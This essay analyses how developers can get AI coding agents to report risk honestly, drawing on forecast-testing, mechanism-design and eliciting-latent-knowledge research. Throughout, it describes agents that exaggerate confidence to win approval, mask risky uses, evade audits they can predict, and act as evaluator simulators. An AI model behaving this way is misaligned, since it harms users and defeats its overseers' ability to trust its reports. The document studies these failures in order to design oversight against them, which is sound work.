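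Likelihood ratios are also more sensitive to repeated cases than long-run frequencies are. If an honest agent attempts the same unlucky task three times, and the developer counts each attempt as a separate use, the ratio rises by a factor of 1,000. The same three reports would hardly change a long-run frequency.

### Small exaggerations

For risks that aren't close to 0 or 1, a better test helps much less. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do et al., 2026) studies agents that exaggerate their confidence to get permission to act. It proves that detecting an exaggeration of size Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² observations, so halving the exaggeration quadruples the data needed. The paper measures exaggeration against the agent's actual success rate, so the developer has to see the outcomes or trust reports of them.

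If the developer accepts a 5% chance of error in each direction, then by the paper's formula about 6/Δ² uses are enough to expose an exaggeration of size Δ. That is 600 uses for an exaggeration of ten percentage points and 60,000 for one point. At 200 uses a day, 60,000 uses take about ten months.

If an agent claims certainty, exposing a false claim takes only about 1/Δ observations, so a few thousand uses can refute a claim of zero risk when the true risk is 1 in 1,000.

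A small lie can cost more in total than a large one because it takes much longer to expose. Suppose the coding agent's true risk is 33% and it claims 32%, just low enough to avoid the reservation. Late calls then cost 1.32 per use, 0.02 more than the reservation would have. Over 60,000 uses, this adds up to 1,200. An agent that claims 10% when the truth is 40% wastes 0.30 per use, but the same formula requires only 67 observations to expose it, so the total is about 20.

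### Updates and new users

All these calculations assume that the risk stays the same. But developers update their models, rewrite the models' instructions and open them to new groups of users, and each of these changes can alter the share of risky uses.

Suppose an agent truthfully reports a risk of 10%. After 10,000 uses, the developer opens the agent to a new group of users, and the risk rises to 15%. The frequency test still compares the whole record with the original claim. About 6,000 uses later, the observed frequency leaves the window, and the agent fails the test at every use from then on. If the fine is l², the agent is fined about 256 million for the first failure, although everything it reported was true at the time.

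The old record also delays the discovery of the change. If the developer had started a new record when the new users arrived, the five-point gap would have appeared after about 1,800 uses instead of 6,000.

Drift can also hide an error. Suppose an agent claims a 10% risk, but its actual risk is 5% for the first 1,000 uses and 15% for the next 1,000. The record will usually stay inside the window and end near 10%. The developer will have reserved too much review for the first half and too little for the second, and the test won't reveal either mistake.

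The developer can ask for a new distribution after every change and test it only against later uses, but each new record starts with a wide window. An agent that is updated every 1,000 uses never faces a window narrower than 6.4 points, so it can usually lie by two or three points without being caught. The developer also has to decide when a new distribution is due, because an agent that could decide this itself could restart its record whenever it was about to fail.

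A huge fine makes little sense when the developer's own update may have caused the failure. In *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, the receiver can respond to a failed test by ignoring the forecast and taking a default action. For the coding agent, the default could be to reserve a reviewer for every use until a new record has built up. This costs 1.3 per use, which is modest if the alarm was mistaken. But it is also a mild punishment for a deliberate lie, much weaker than the unlimited fines the theorem assumes.

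### Copies of the same model

Developers often run many copies of a model at once. The copies have the same weaknesses and may be working on the same code or receiving the same malicious instructions, so even honest copies can fail the test for coordination.

Suppose that two copies of the coding agent work side by side and both truthfully report a risk of 40%. If their cases were independent, both would report a risky use in 16% of rounds. If they instead work on the same kind of change in half of the rounds, and their case types always match in those rounds, both will report a risky use in 28% of rounds. The 12-point excess falls outside the window after about 230 rounds, and both truthful copies then pay growing fines for the rest of the deployment. Even if their case types matched this way in only 5% of rounds, they would start to fail after about 43,000 rounds.

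The developer can't drop the test, because copies of a model might coordinate their lies especially easily. Identical systems with identical information may make the same choice without communicating.

A better solution may be to treat all the copies as one reporter, which removes the need for an independence test. The reporter would have to state the probability of every combination of case types. With ten copies and two case types, there are 1,024 combinations, so a typical one has a probability of around 1 in 1,000, and the frequency test needs millions of rounds to provide useful evidence about it. It would be more practical to ask only for the distribution of the number of risky uses per round. That number has only eleven possible values, and it is what the developer needs to know to reserve reviewers.

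Correlation also makes a record look longer than it is. If ten copies always encounter the same case type, 1,000 uses contain only 100 independent cases. A developer who applied the window for 1,000 uses would fail an honest record nearly one time in five. Counting rounds instead of uses avoids this error.

### Forecasters who know nothing

Results in a separate literature show that a large class of tests cannot distinguish an expert from a forecaster who knows nothing about the subject but knows how the test works.

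Much of this work concerns calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecast a 30% chance of rain, and similarly for every other probability she uses. In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) proved that a forecaster who can choose her forecasts partly at random can become calibrated on any sequence of weather, even if she knows no meteorology.

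Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, give a simpler example, where the tester checks only whether the average forecast matches the overall frequency of rain. Their ignorant forecaster starts with 50%, then in effect forecasts 100% if it rained the day before and 0% if it didn't. The sum of the forecasts never differs from the number of rainy days by more than half a day, so after 1,000 days the average is within 0.05 percentage points of the true frequency. If the true probability of rain were 40% every day, an honest forecaster who said so would typically be off by 1.5 points.

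*The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) shows that a cleverer test won't help as long as it rarely rejects a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. The proof treats forecasting as a game against Nature. If Nature had to announce in advance the random process behind the weather, the forecaster could copy its probabilities and would probably pass, because the test rarely rejects the truth. The minimax theorem, a result about games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, then implies that the forecaster has a randomized strategy that does about as well without the announcement.

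Larger penalties don't help either. Olszewski and Sandroni consider contracts that pay the forecaster in advance and punish her if the test later rejects her forecasts. They find that an ignorant forecaster will accept any such contract that an expert would accept, even if she judges it by its worst case. Shmaya proved in 2008 that practically any test based on period-by-period predictions and outcomes is open to the same manipulation, even with an infinite record.

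### One statement or many

None of these theorems applies to a single risk figure that a tester compares with independent cases of constant risk. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) uses this situation as an example of a test that an ignorant forecaster can't manipulate. To pass, the forecaster must give the same forecast every day, and it must equal the long-run frequency. A forecaster who doesn't know the frequency has to guess it before seeing any data and can't correct the guess later.

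An agent that guesses can still get lucky when the record is finite. If it picks a number at random between 0 and 1, and its true risk isn't near 0 or 1, the number will fall within the window about 13% of the time after 1,000 uses, but only about 0.6% of the time after a million.

Requiring a forecaster to state everything in advance doesn't by itself prevent manipulation. Olszewski and Sandroni's 2008 theorem still holds when the forecaster starts by submitting a plan that gives a forecast for every possible history, if the tester looks only at the forecasts for the history that occurred. "Repeat yesterday's weather" is such a plan. The frequency test is safe from this plan only because the model assumes a constant risk and the forecaster reports one number.

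The theorem also covers cases where the probability may change between periods within a known range, such as 5% to 15%, which might describe an AI system whose risk drifts. But if the developer deals with drift by letting the system revise its forecast before every use, a system that knows nothing about its own risk can pass.

Even when the risk is constant, a false report is hard to expose if the agent is allowed to be unsure what the risk is. For example, an agent could report that its risk is either 5% or 15%, with equal probability, and then revise its forecast as cases come in. Sandroni and Shmaya show that if a test must accept all honest forecasts of this kind, an ignorant forecaster can pass it on any finite record. They construct a test that works, but it needs an infinite record, which no developer will have.

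| Result | What the forecaster provides | Does it apply to one fixed risk figure? |
|---|---|---|
| Foster and Vohra, 1998 | A new forecast each period | No |
| Sandroni, 2003 | A new forecast each period | No |
| Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008 | A new forecast each period, or a complete plan of forecasts in advance | No, if the risk is constant and cases are independent |
| Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013 (finite records) | Forecasts that may change as the forecaster learns a constant risk | No, if the forecaster must commit to one figure |

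A developer who asks for a new distribution after each update is somewhere in between. If every statement covers the same number of uses and the developer compares the average of all the statements with the overall record, the agent can pass by repeating the previous period's frequency. The developer should therefore test each statement only against the uses it covers. The agent then has to commit to one number per period, but each period needs enough uses for the test to work.

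If the developer wants a fresh forecast for each use, a scoring rule reveals more than a calibration test. Foster and Hart, in *Calibeating*, recommend judging expertise by the Brier score, which combines calibration with a measure of how well the forecasts sort cases into different groups. If it rains independently on 40% of days, a forecaster who repeats yesterday's weather averages a Brier penalty of 0.48, while one who always says 40% averages 0.24.

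But a score is easier to use for comparing forecasters than for certifying that one is good. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, point out that the best achievable score depends on the true probabilities, which the tester doesn't know. A penalty of 0.24 is the best possible if every use has the same 40% risk, but poor if an expert could have told from the task which uses would be risky.

Another way to make testing work is to restrict the possible explanations of the data. Pomatto's *Testable Forecasts* assumes that the forecasts fit a known set of probability laws and works out when a test can separate informed forecasters from uninformed ones. The best tests are then likelihood-ratio tests. A developer using this approach has to state in advance how the risk may vary, for example that it changes only when a new version comes out. If the agent's risk also changes at other times, the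 test may reject an honest report.

Foster and Vohra's survey also describes how limited computing power can restrict manipulation. Lance Fortnow and Vohra designed a quick test that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by factoring large numbers, which no known method does efficiently on an ordinary computer. The impossibility theorems prove that a successful strategy exists, but using it may take far more computation than running the test.

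All of this research assumes that the tester sees what really happened. If the record is just the agent's own reports, an agent with no idea of its risk can pass the frequency test without any of these strategies. It could claim that 10% of its uses are risky and then label a random tenth of them as risky.

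## When the harm falls on someone other than the reporter

If users bear the harm from unreviewed risky uses, the coding agent does best by claiming that none of its uses will be risky, whatever the true figure is. It then gets 5.0 per use instead of the 3.7 it would get for honesty, and it passes the frequency test as long as it never reports a risky use. With risks to users and the public, the harm normally falls on someone other than the agent. A leaked password harms the account's owner, while the system that wrote the faulty code loses nothing unless the developer arranges a penalty.

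### The example when users bear the harm

Suppose the true risk is still 40%, and the developer plans and charges as before. When the agent bore the harm, it lost an average of 3 per use from the masking needed to support a claim of 10%. Now users bear that loss, and the agent keeps 4.6.

| Reported risk | Share of uses masked | Agent's payoff | Users' loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (true) | None | 3.70 | 0.00 | 3.70 |
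| 32% | 8% | 3.72 | 0.80 | 2.92 |
| 10% | 30% | 4.60 | 3.00 | 1.60 |
| 0% | 40% | 5.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 |

In Satchidanandan and Dahleh's payoff formula, masking lowers a reporter's payoff only by the harm it suffers itself, which is now zero. A consistent reporter is left with W*(θ̂), the welfare the developer could reach if the claim were true, which is highest when the reporter claims zero risk. An agent with a true risk of 1% and one with a true risk of 90% will both claim 0%, so the developer learns nothing from either claim.

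The rule can work even if the agent bears only part of the harm. Claiming 0% saves the agent 1.3 per use but requires it to mask 40% of its uses, so it gains only if it loses less than 1.3 / 0.4 = 3.25 on each masked use. With a harm of 10, reporting truthfully is still its best choice if it bears at least 32.5% of the harm.

The assumption that failed is private values, which means that a decision's value to each participant depends only on that participant's own information. Values are interdependent when a decision's value to one person depends on what someone else knows. The users' values are interdependent with the agent's information, because skipping a review harms them only if the use is risky, and the agent alone knows whether it is.

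### What payments based on reports can't do

Jehiel and Moldovanu (2001) proved in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations* that a better payment rule generally cannot solve this problem if the planner must settle the payments using only the reports.

One of their theorems covers a case close to the coding agent's. A participant has information that matters to others but doesn't affect its own value, and it also has a private stake in the decision. If the best decision depends on both, and participants' information is statistically independent, no payment rule can guarantee both honest reports and the best decision.

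To see why, suppose the cost of the delay varies between agents, and only the agent itself knows its cost. Take two agents with the same delay cost but risks of 20% and 40%. Neither suffers any harm, and each can produce any pattern of reports that the other can, so they have the same preferences over all the offers the developer could make. An offer that persuades one to accept a reviewer therefore also persuades the other, unless both are indifferent. The developer could make agents with a delay cost of 0.3 indifferent by paying 0.3 for accepting a reviewer, but then every agent with a delay cost of 0.2 accepts and every agent with a delay cost of 0.4 refuses, whatever their risk.

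The proof depends on the private stake. In the original example, the developer knows that the delay costs 0.3, so it could refund this amount and charge nothing. The agent would then get 5 whatever it reported, so it would have no motive to lie but also none to be honest. A flat payment like this might be enough for a system that already tends to tell the truth.

Having the agent bear even a small share of the harm helps if the developer is willing to change the charges. Jehiel and Moldovanu also show that when each participant's private information is a single number, honesty and good decisions are compatible if that number affects the participant's own ranking of the options in the same direction as it affects society's. Suppose the agent bears a tenth of the harm, or 1 per unreviewed risky use. The developer could charge it 0.5 for each late call and pay it 0.1375 for accepting a reservation.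 Reporting a risky use then costs the agent less than masking it. After the payment, the reservation costs the agent 0.1625, which equals the expected cost of late calls at a risk of 32.5%, so the agent prefers the reservation exactly when the developer should.

This doesn't extend far beyond one number. Suppose the developer has one reviewer, who can check for either security flaws or data loss. The agent knows how much harm each check would prevent, and it bears 10% of the harm from security flaws but 20% of the harm from data loss. It will favor the data-loss check too often, and no fixed pair of payments for the two options corrects this at every combination of risks. Jehiel and Moldovanu's main theorem implies that, in a case like this one, the agent's share of the total effect has to be the same under both options, which would happen only by coincidence if the shares are arbitrary.

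### Asking the people who were harmed

These impossibility results assume that nobody observes how the decision turned out for them before the payments are final. Mezzetti drops that assumption. His planner settles the payments only after participants make a second report, on what the outcome was worth to them. Each participant then receives the total value that the others reported, minus an amount that the participant can't influence. A participant's own value plus this payment equals everyone's total value minus that amount. Someone who misleads the planner in the first report therefore lowers their own payoff by the group's whole loss.

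In the coding agent example, a user harmed by a masked use reports a loss of 10, and the developer deducts 10 from the agent's credit. The agent's total payoff is then 3.7 for telling the truth, 1.6 for claiming 10% and 1.0 for claiming 0%, as in the table above. The developer doesn't have to know in advance which uses are risky, because the users tell it afterwards.

However, users have only a weak incentive to report honestly. *Dynamic Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Nath, Zoeter and colleagues, 2015) points out that participants in Mezzetti's second round are indifferent between honesty and lying, since their reports affect only other people's payments. If reporting a loss takes ten minutes, a user who cares only about their own payoff won't do it. If the developer compensates users for the losses they report, users have a reason to exaggerate. Nath and colleagues construct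 a version of the mechanism for repeated decisions in which honesty is strictly better.

A harder problem is that users may not know what happened to them. A flaw in password-handling code might go unexploited for two years, and by then the developer has replaced the agent. A harm of 10 spread over 10,000 people amounts to 0.001 each, which nobody will report. Someone whose data was stolen may never find out, or may be unable to trace the theft to one change in one program. Kunimoto and Zhang, in the 2026 version of their paper on two-person trade, consider traders who learn only part of the facts from their own payoffs. They find that voluntary trade can still be approximately efficient under a condition on how the traders' values depend on each other, and describe where that condition fails.

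In the coding example, incomplete reporting doesn't by itself make the mechanism fail. If users report a random half of the harm, the agent loses 5 on average for a masked case, which is still above 3.25. If they report only a tenth, a developer that knows the reporting rate can multiply each reported loss to compensate.

But harm rarely goes unnoticed at random. Suppose users always notice half of the risky uses and never notice the other half, and the agent can tell which are which. The agent can then claim a risk of 20%, honestly report the cases that users would notice, and mask the rest. It pays a charge of 0.8 and keeps 4.2, although users report half of all potential harm on average. Multiplying the reported losses doesn't help, because there are no reported losses for the masked cases.

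### Audits and fines

The developer can also look for masked cases itself. If it finds each one with probability a and fines the agent F, the expected fine for a masked case is aF. In the example, reporting truthfully is then the agent's best policy if aF is at least 3.25. A developer that audits 2% of the uses reported as safe, and always recognizes a masked case, needs a fine of about 163.

That figure assumes a true risk of 40%, but the developer doesn't know the true risk. At a true risk of 20%, an honest agent loses 0.8 per use to late calls. It could avoid that whole loss by masking every risky use, which would save it 4 per masked case. aF has to be at least 4 to keep the agent honest at every level of risk.

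| Share of masked cases found | Fine needed at 40% risk | Fine needed at any risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 325 | 400 |
| 2% | 163 | 200 |
| 10% | 33 | 40 |
| 50% | 6.5 | 8 |
| 80% | 4.1 | 5 |

An AI system has no savings to pay a fine from, so a developer can't make audits as rare as it likes by raising the fine. If the most the developer can take away is the credit of 5 for one use, it has to find 80% of the masked cases. Suppose an audit costs 1, the same as a reserved reviewer. At a true risk of 20%, late calls cost 0.8 per use and audits add 0.64, for a total of 1.44. The developer could instead ignore the agent's reports and reserve a reviewer for every use, which would cost 1.3.

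Permanent withdrawal is a bigger threat. With 2% audits, an agent that claims 0% and masks every risky use lasts about 125 uses on average before the developer catches it. It gains from the lie only if the deployment is shorter than about 80 uses, assuming it values future credit as much as present credit. It isn't clear that a language model values future credit at all. And in a long deployment, users would lose about 500 on average before the withdrawal.

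During training, the developer can set F to any value, but a model can learn only from the fines it receives. With 2% audits, a model that masks 100 risky uses has a 13% chance of never being fined. Honest agents also receive large fines when auditors make mistakes. If auditors wrongly classify 1% of safe uses as risky, then at the same audit rate and a fine of 200, an honest agent loses only 0.04 per safe use on average, but it occasionally loses 200 for a true report.

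If auditors miss flaws at random, a is lower, but the developer can compensate with a larger fine. Friedl and colleagues distinguish these noisy mistakes from learnable ones, which the agent can predict. If auditors always miss one kind of flaw, a is zero for that kind, even if they find 95% of masked cases overall. The same is true if the agent can predict which uses the developer will audit and masks only the others.

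The developer can leave the fine at 5 and reduce what the agent gains by lying. With 2% audits, the average fine for a masked case is only 0.1. The developer could charge 0.08 for each late call and pay the agent 0.274 for accepting a reservation. Honesty is then the agent's best policy, but only by a tiny margin. At a true risk of 40%, the agent ends up with 4.974 per use if it tells the truth and 4.960 if it claims 0%.

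With margins this thin, the developer has to know almost exactly how much the agent loses from each outcome. If the agent loses 0.35 from the delay instead of 0.3, it will avoid the reservation at any risk below 95%. With the original charges, the same error would move the threshold only from 32.5% to about 34%. Small charges therefore suit a developer that understands the system's motives well, while large ones need a fine the developer may be unable to impose.

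The auditor could be a second AI system. Daddario, McLean and Postlewaite (2023) study buyers whose private signals are all correlated with the same underlying facts, and use that correlation to elicit the signals before applying a VCG payment. A developer could similarly ask the second system about each use and fine the agent when the two disagree. Suppose the second system flags 80% of risky uses and 10% of safe ones, and the agent is fined 5 whenever it reports "safe" and the second system flags the use. The agent then loses 4 on average for each risky use it masks, but an honest agent also loses 0.5 on average for each safe use. Jehiel and Moldovanu note that payments based on correlation may have to grow without limit as the correlation weakens. If the second system is a copy of the agent and masks the same cases, it provides no check.

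### When nobody can check the answer

If no auditor would recognize a masked case, a is zero and no fine is large enough. AI researchers study this situation as eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows about facts its developers can't observe. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, posed the problem in 2021. The main example in ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge* is a model that predicts what cameras will show. Someone might tamper with the cameras so that everything looks fine, and the model might represent the tampering internally without revealing it in its predictions.

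In June 2026, Friedl and colleagues proved an impossibility theorem about this problem. They call an answer honest if it is the one the agent considers most probable. An evaluation simulator instead gives the answer the evaluator will consider most probable. For the coding agent, the evaluator is a reviewer who labels each use as risky or safe, and the agent earns a reward when its report matches the label.

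If the reviewer is always right during training, an honest agent and an evaluation simulator give the same reports and earn the same rewards. They differ only after training, on flaws too subtle for the reviewer to notice, where the simulator reports "safe" because the reviewer would have said so. A training method that selects agents only by their training performance cannot distinguish them. Friedl and colleagues conclude that it may produce the simulator, even if all the feedback was correct.

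The result is worse if the reviewer makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict. An honest agent loses reward on the uses the reviewer gets wrong, so every agent that maximizes its reward is an evaluation simulator.

These theorems assume that the developer and the agent describe the world with the same variables, and that the agent is never mistaken about what it observes. The theorem about predictable mistakes also requires that the agent's answer affect its reward only directly. A coding agent's report can determine whether a reviewer looks at the use at all, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover that case. But an agent that can keep evidence from the reviewer by saying "safe" doesn't seem any easier to train.

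The theorems are about single answers, such as "this use is risky", so they apply to case types and not directly to the risk distribution. But a developer that can't check the case types has nothing reliable to compare the distribution with.

The theorem about perfect feedback shows only that training may produce a simulator, not how likely that is. It also doesn't rule out methods that examine more than the agent's behavior. *Did you lie?* (2026) tests one such method. After a model has answered, it is asked whether it lied, and a classifier reads its internal activations at the point where it answers yes or no. The median balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared) across models was 0.82. Asking instead whether the model had been honest or truthful lowered the median to 0.79.

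The researchers set the detector to flag 1% of ordinary responses. If it also flagged 1% of honest answers in the test, a balanced accuracy of 0.82 would mean it caught about 65% of lies. A developer could run such a detector on every use, and at that detection rate a fine of 5 would be enough in the example with a 40% risk. This assumes the detector works as well on masked case types as on the lies in the test, and that the agent doesn't learn to evade it.

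Other proposals try to change what the model learns. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes training a model under oversight of varying quality and telling it how good the oversight is. In deployment, the developer asks for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. The training rewards the model for distinguishing what a weak reviewer would accept from what a better one would, but the model has to generalize to an evaluator that was absent from training.

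*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a predictor that must state which hidden facts its conclusions rely on. Training penalizes explanations with inconsistent probabilities, so a plausible explanation that doesn't support the conclusion should score badly. The paper concedes that this doesn't fully solve ELK, but argues that its safety guarantees don't require a full solution.

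Results so far are discouraging. ARC offered prizes for solutions in early 2022, and its *ELK prize results* lists 197 proposals and 32 prizes, but most of the proposals explored approaches that ARC had already considered. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods for steering models on tasks that people can't supervise, using datasets they built around three realistic difficulties. Some combinations of methods did better than the individual methods, but none performed reliably on all three difficulties.

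### Expensive checks and impossible ones

Many of a coding agent's uses can be checked, but only slowly. Given two days, a competent reviewer could settle whether a change is risky, but the developer can't spend two days on every change. It can do so for a random sample, which will contain the same kinds of uses as the whole deployment. The evaluator is then right about the cases that matter, so Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem doesn't apply, and the developer has to make aF large enough.

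Some flaws are hard to find but easy to confirm once somebody points them out, so the developer can easily verify a report that a use is risky, but not a report that it is safe. Paying a bonus for each confirmed risk would encourage the agent to report such risks without the need for audits, but it could also encourage the agent to create risks in order to report them.

Neither audits nor bonuses will help if even a thorough review can't settle the question, but better tools can make it possible to settle later. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, which astronomers could only infer from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. A developer that keeps full records can recheck old "safe" reports when it has better tools. The results would improve its estimate of the risk, but they would deter masking only if the developer could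 still penalize the system that made the reports.

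## When permission to act depends on the reported risk

An agent rewarded only for the accuracy of its risk report does best by reporting honestly. If the report also determines whether the agent may act without review, an agent that values acting alone will understate its risk whenever it values approval more than the accuracy score it loses. This is nearly always the case close to the approval threshold, because a small lie lowers the score very little.

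In this setting, the developer charges no VCG payments. It scores the agent's reports with a strictly proper scoring rule and uses an approval gate, which lets the agent act without review if its reported confidence is high enough. Confidence is the stated probability that a use will turn out well, so a risk of 40% is a confidence of 0.6. The developer also has to learn how each use turned out from someone other than the agent, because the agent could otherwise earn a perfect score by masking.

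### Honest reporting without a gate

Under the Brier score, an agent that has a true confidence of p but reports r gets an expected penalty (r − p)² higher than if it had reported p. Misreporting by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the expected penalty, and misreporting by 0.01 adds only 0.0001.

Lovén (2026), in *Honest Reporting in Scored Oversight*, finds the same pattern in the pseudospherical rules, another family of strictly proper rules. Honesty is a dominant strategy under all of them, and the penalty for a small lie again grows with the square of its size. The paper also bounds how strongly these rules penalize an agent for claiming more or less precision than it has. In its geometric model of oversight, one term destabilizes honest reporting and another penalizes misreporting. If the developer scores at most four independent aspects of the outcome, the destabilizing term never exceeds 73.24% of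 the penalizing one.

The margin depends heavily on the number of aspects. The highest ratios in the paper's grid are about 9% for two aspects, 32% for three and 70% for four. With five, the margin holds only for some settings of the rule, and with six or seven it failed at every setting tested. Honesty remains optimal even where the margin fails. The bounds are computed numerically, and the paper estimates the numerical errors rather than rigorously bounding them.

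This margin does not protect against other incentives. Lovén does not consider agents that gain something besides the score. If such a gain grows in proportion to the size of the lie, it will outweigh a penalty that grows with the square of that size, at least for small lies.

### How a gate moves the report

Lovén and colleagues add a gate to the agent's payoff. With the Brier score, an agent that reports r gets

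−w_C × (r − p)² + w_A × R × q(r)

Here w_C is the weight on accuracy, w_A is the weight on acting autonomously, R is the reward for the task, and q(r) is the probability that the developer approves a report of r. Approval is worth w_A × R to the agent.

Suppose first that the gate is smooth, so that a slightly higher report makes approval slightly more likely. At the best report, the last bit of exaggeration costs exactly as much accuracy as it gains in approval:

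2 × w_C × (r − p) = w_A × R × q′(r)

where q′ is the slope of the gate. The report therefore exceeds the truth by about w_A R q′ / (2 w_C). If approval is worth 0.04 of the accuracy weight and the gate has a slope of 1, the agent adds 0.02 to its confidence.

That shift is the same at every level of confidence, so it is most harmful for rare risks. An agent with a true risk of 1% would report no risk. The logarithmic score penalizes a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual outcome. Under this score, the shift is w_A R q′ × p(1 − p) / w_C, and with the same numbers the agent would report about 0.96% instead of 1%.

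With a sharp threshold, exaggerating gains the agent nothing unless its report reaches the threshold, so it reports either its true confidence or the threshold itself. It reports the threshold when the value of approval, w_A R, exceeds the accuracy weight, w_C, times the squared gap between the threshold and its true confidence. If the threshold is 0.8 and its true confidence is 0.6, the squared gap is 0.04, so the agent exaggerates whenever w_A R is more than 0.04 w_C.

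| True confidence | Gap to a threshold of 0.8 | The agent exaggerates if approval is worth more than this share of the accuracy weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

The coding agent faces a threshold of this kind because the developer reserves a reviewer when the reported risk is above 32.5%. Suppose the developer replaces all its charges with a Brier penalty with a weight of 30. (The developer can add a fixed bonus to offset the average penalty without changing the incentives.) Avoiding the delay is worth 0.3 per use to the agent. If the true risk is 40%, claiming 32.5% adds 30 × 0.075², or about 0.17, to the agent's expected penalty, so the agent lies. A weight above 53 would keep this agent honest, but an agent with a true risk of 34% would need a weight above 1,300. An agent whose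 true risk is close enough above the threshold gains by lying at any weight.

### Helpfulness, calibration and autonomy

Lovén and colleagues also prove that an agent can't be fully helpful, calibrated and autonomous at once. An agent is helpful if it always chooses the action with the highest reward, calibrated if it always reports its true probability of success, and autonomous if the developer always approves its requests. The theorem assumes that the score is strictly proper and that, on some share of tasks, the best action's true probability of success falls below the approval threshold.

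On each of those tasks, an agent that is both helpful and calibrated chooses the best action and reports a probability below the threshold, so the gate is more likely to refuse than to approve. If 30% of tasks are like this and the threshold is sharp, the agent can act alone on at most 70% of tasks. This result is close to a restatement of what a gate is for, and by itself it doesn't predict what an agent will do. The reason to expect exaggeration is the payoff calculation above.

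Under a sharp threshold, an agent can meet any two of the goals. It can choose the best action, report honestly and accept review, or it can choose the best action and exaggerate that action's reliability. It can also switch to a more reliable but less useful action, such as a small patch instead of a full rewrite, if each task has an alternative reliable enough to clear the threshold.

The impossibility disappears if the agent only has to be calibrated, meaning that its reports match its success rates on average. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a success probability of 0.95 and half have 0.75. If it reports 0.85 every time, it is calibrated, because it succeeds on 85% of its tasks. It also clears a threshold of 0.8 every time, so it never has to give up the best action. But the developer approves all the 0.75 tasks, which the threshold should have stopped.

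Standard calibration audits use this weaker definition, so they can't detect such pooling. The Brier score does penalize it, by an average of 0.01 in this example. Raising only the 0.75 reports to 0.8 would add an average penalty of only 0.00125, so an agent facing the score would prefer that to pooling.

To reserve reviewers in advance, the developer needs only an accurate average. A risk distribution that the agent states once is already a pooled report. Pooled figures cause problems when the developer uses them to decide which individual uses to review.

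### Selection and training

Lovén and colleagues tested the predicted exaggeration by giving the language model Qwen-2.5-7B 100 tasks with known answers: 40 in arithmetic, 30 on facts and 30 in programming. For each task they sampled up to 32 answers and kept the one with the highest payoff, which combined a Brier penalty with a bonus for clearing the threshold. They ran 540 configurations, covering six sample sizes, six weights on the bonus, three thresholds and five random seeds.

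The confidence figure was the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens (pieces of text) in its answer. The researchers had first asked the model to state its confidence in words, but it reported certainty for 93% of the selected answers and 95% confidence for the rest.

| Comparison | Result | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest bonus against no bonus, best of 32 answers | Brier penalty 41% higher | 1.10 |
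| Increasing weights on the bonus | More exaggeration on hard tasks (rank correlation 0.89) | – |
| Best of 32 with a bonus against a single answer, hard tasks | 66% of reports within 0.1 above the 0.7 threshold, against 19% | – |
| Hard tasks against easier ones, with a bonus | Much more exaggeration on hard tasks | 5.35 |
| Best of 32 against a single answer, no bonus | Brier penalty 50% lower | 1.31 |

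Cohen's d measures a difference in standard deviations. A task counts as hard if the model's success rate on it was below the threshold. All five results also held for two other models, gemma2:9b and yi:9b, though the trend with increasing weights was weaker for them.

The most informative comparison is between selection with and without the bonus for approval. Selecting for accuracy alone made the confidence figures much better, and adding the bonus undid part of the improvement. The largest effect, the difference between hard and easier tasks, is the least informative because it was just as large when the researchers selected answers at random. It mainly reflects the models' existing overconfidence on hard tasks.

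The experiment shows what happens when a selection rule rewards approval, and the researchers wrote that reward into the rule. No model learned anything or chose to exaggerate. The selection rule also used the correct answers, which a developer usually won't have. All three models were small, and the researchers revised two of the five statistical tests after first settling on them.

So far, the only result on training is theoretical. Policy-gradient training samples a model's outputs and makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Lovén and colleagues consider a model whose reports vary randomly and symmetrically around an average, as in a bell curve. If that average is the truth, reports equally far above and below it are equally inaccurate, but those above are more likely to gain approval. The first training step therefore raises the average, however small the reward for approval.

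How far the average report then moves depends on the value of approval. Suppose the true confidence is 0.6, the threshold is 0.8 and the reports have a standard deviation of 0.1. Gradual training raises the average report only to about 0.61 if approval is worth 0.04 times the accuracy weight, but to about 0.80 if it is worth 0.1 times that weight.

The result doesn't cover every kind of model. Real confidence reports lie between 0 and 1, so their scatter can't be perfectly symmetric, and the paper gives an example near the lower end of the scale where training at first pushes reports down. With a sharp threshold and no scatter, training by small steps may never reach the much higher reports that win approval. But common methods of training on human preferences include no scoring rule, so nothing in their objective limits exaggeration.

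### Setting the threshold higher

Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) show in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* that if the developer can predict the exaggeration, it can correct for it and make the same decisions as if every report were true.

Under the Brier score, the developer should set the approval threshold above its real standard by the square root of the ratio between the value of approval and the accuracy weight. Suppose it wants to approve tasks with a success probability of at least 0.6, and the value of approval is 0.04 times the accuracy weight. The threshold should then be 0.8. An agent whose true confidence is 0.6 is just willing to claim 0.8, and agents between 0.6 and 0.8 also claim 0.8 and get approval. For agents below 0.6, the accuracy penalty for claiming 0.8 exceeds the value of approval. The developer doesn't need to know how common the different kinds of tasks are to set the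 threshold.

The same adjustment works for the coding agent. With a Brier weight of 30, the square root of 0.3 / 30 is 0.1, so the developer should skip the reservation only if the agent claims a risk of 22.5% or less. An agent with a true risk of 30% will then claim 22.5% and lose about 0.17. An agent with a true risk of 40% would lose about 0.92 by claiming 22.5%, so it reports the truth and gets a reviewer.

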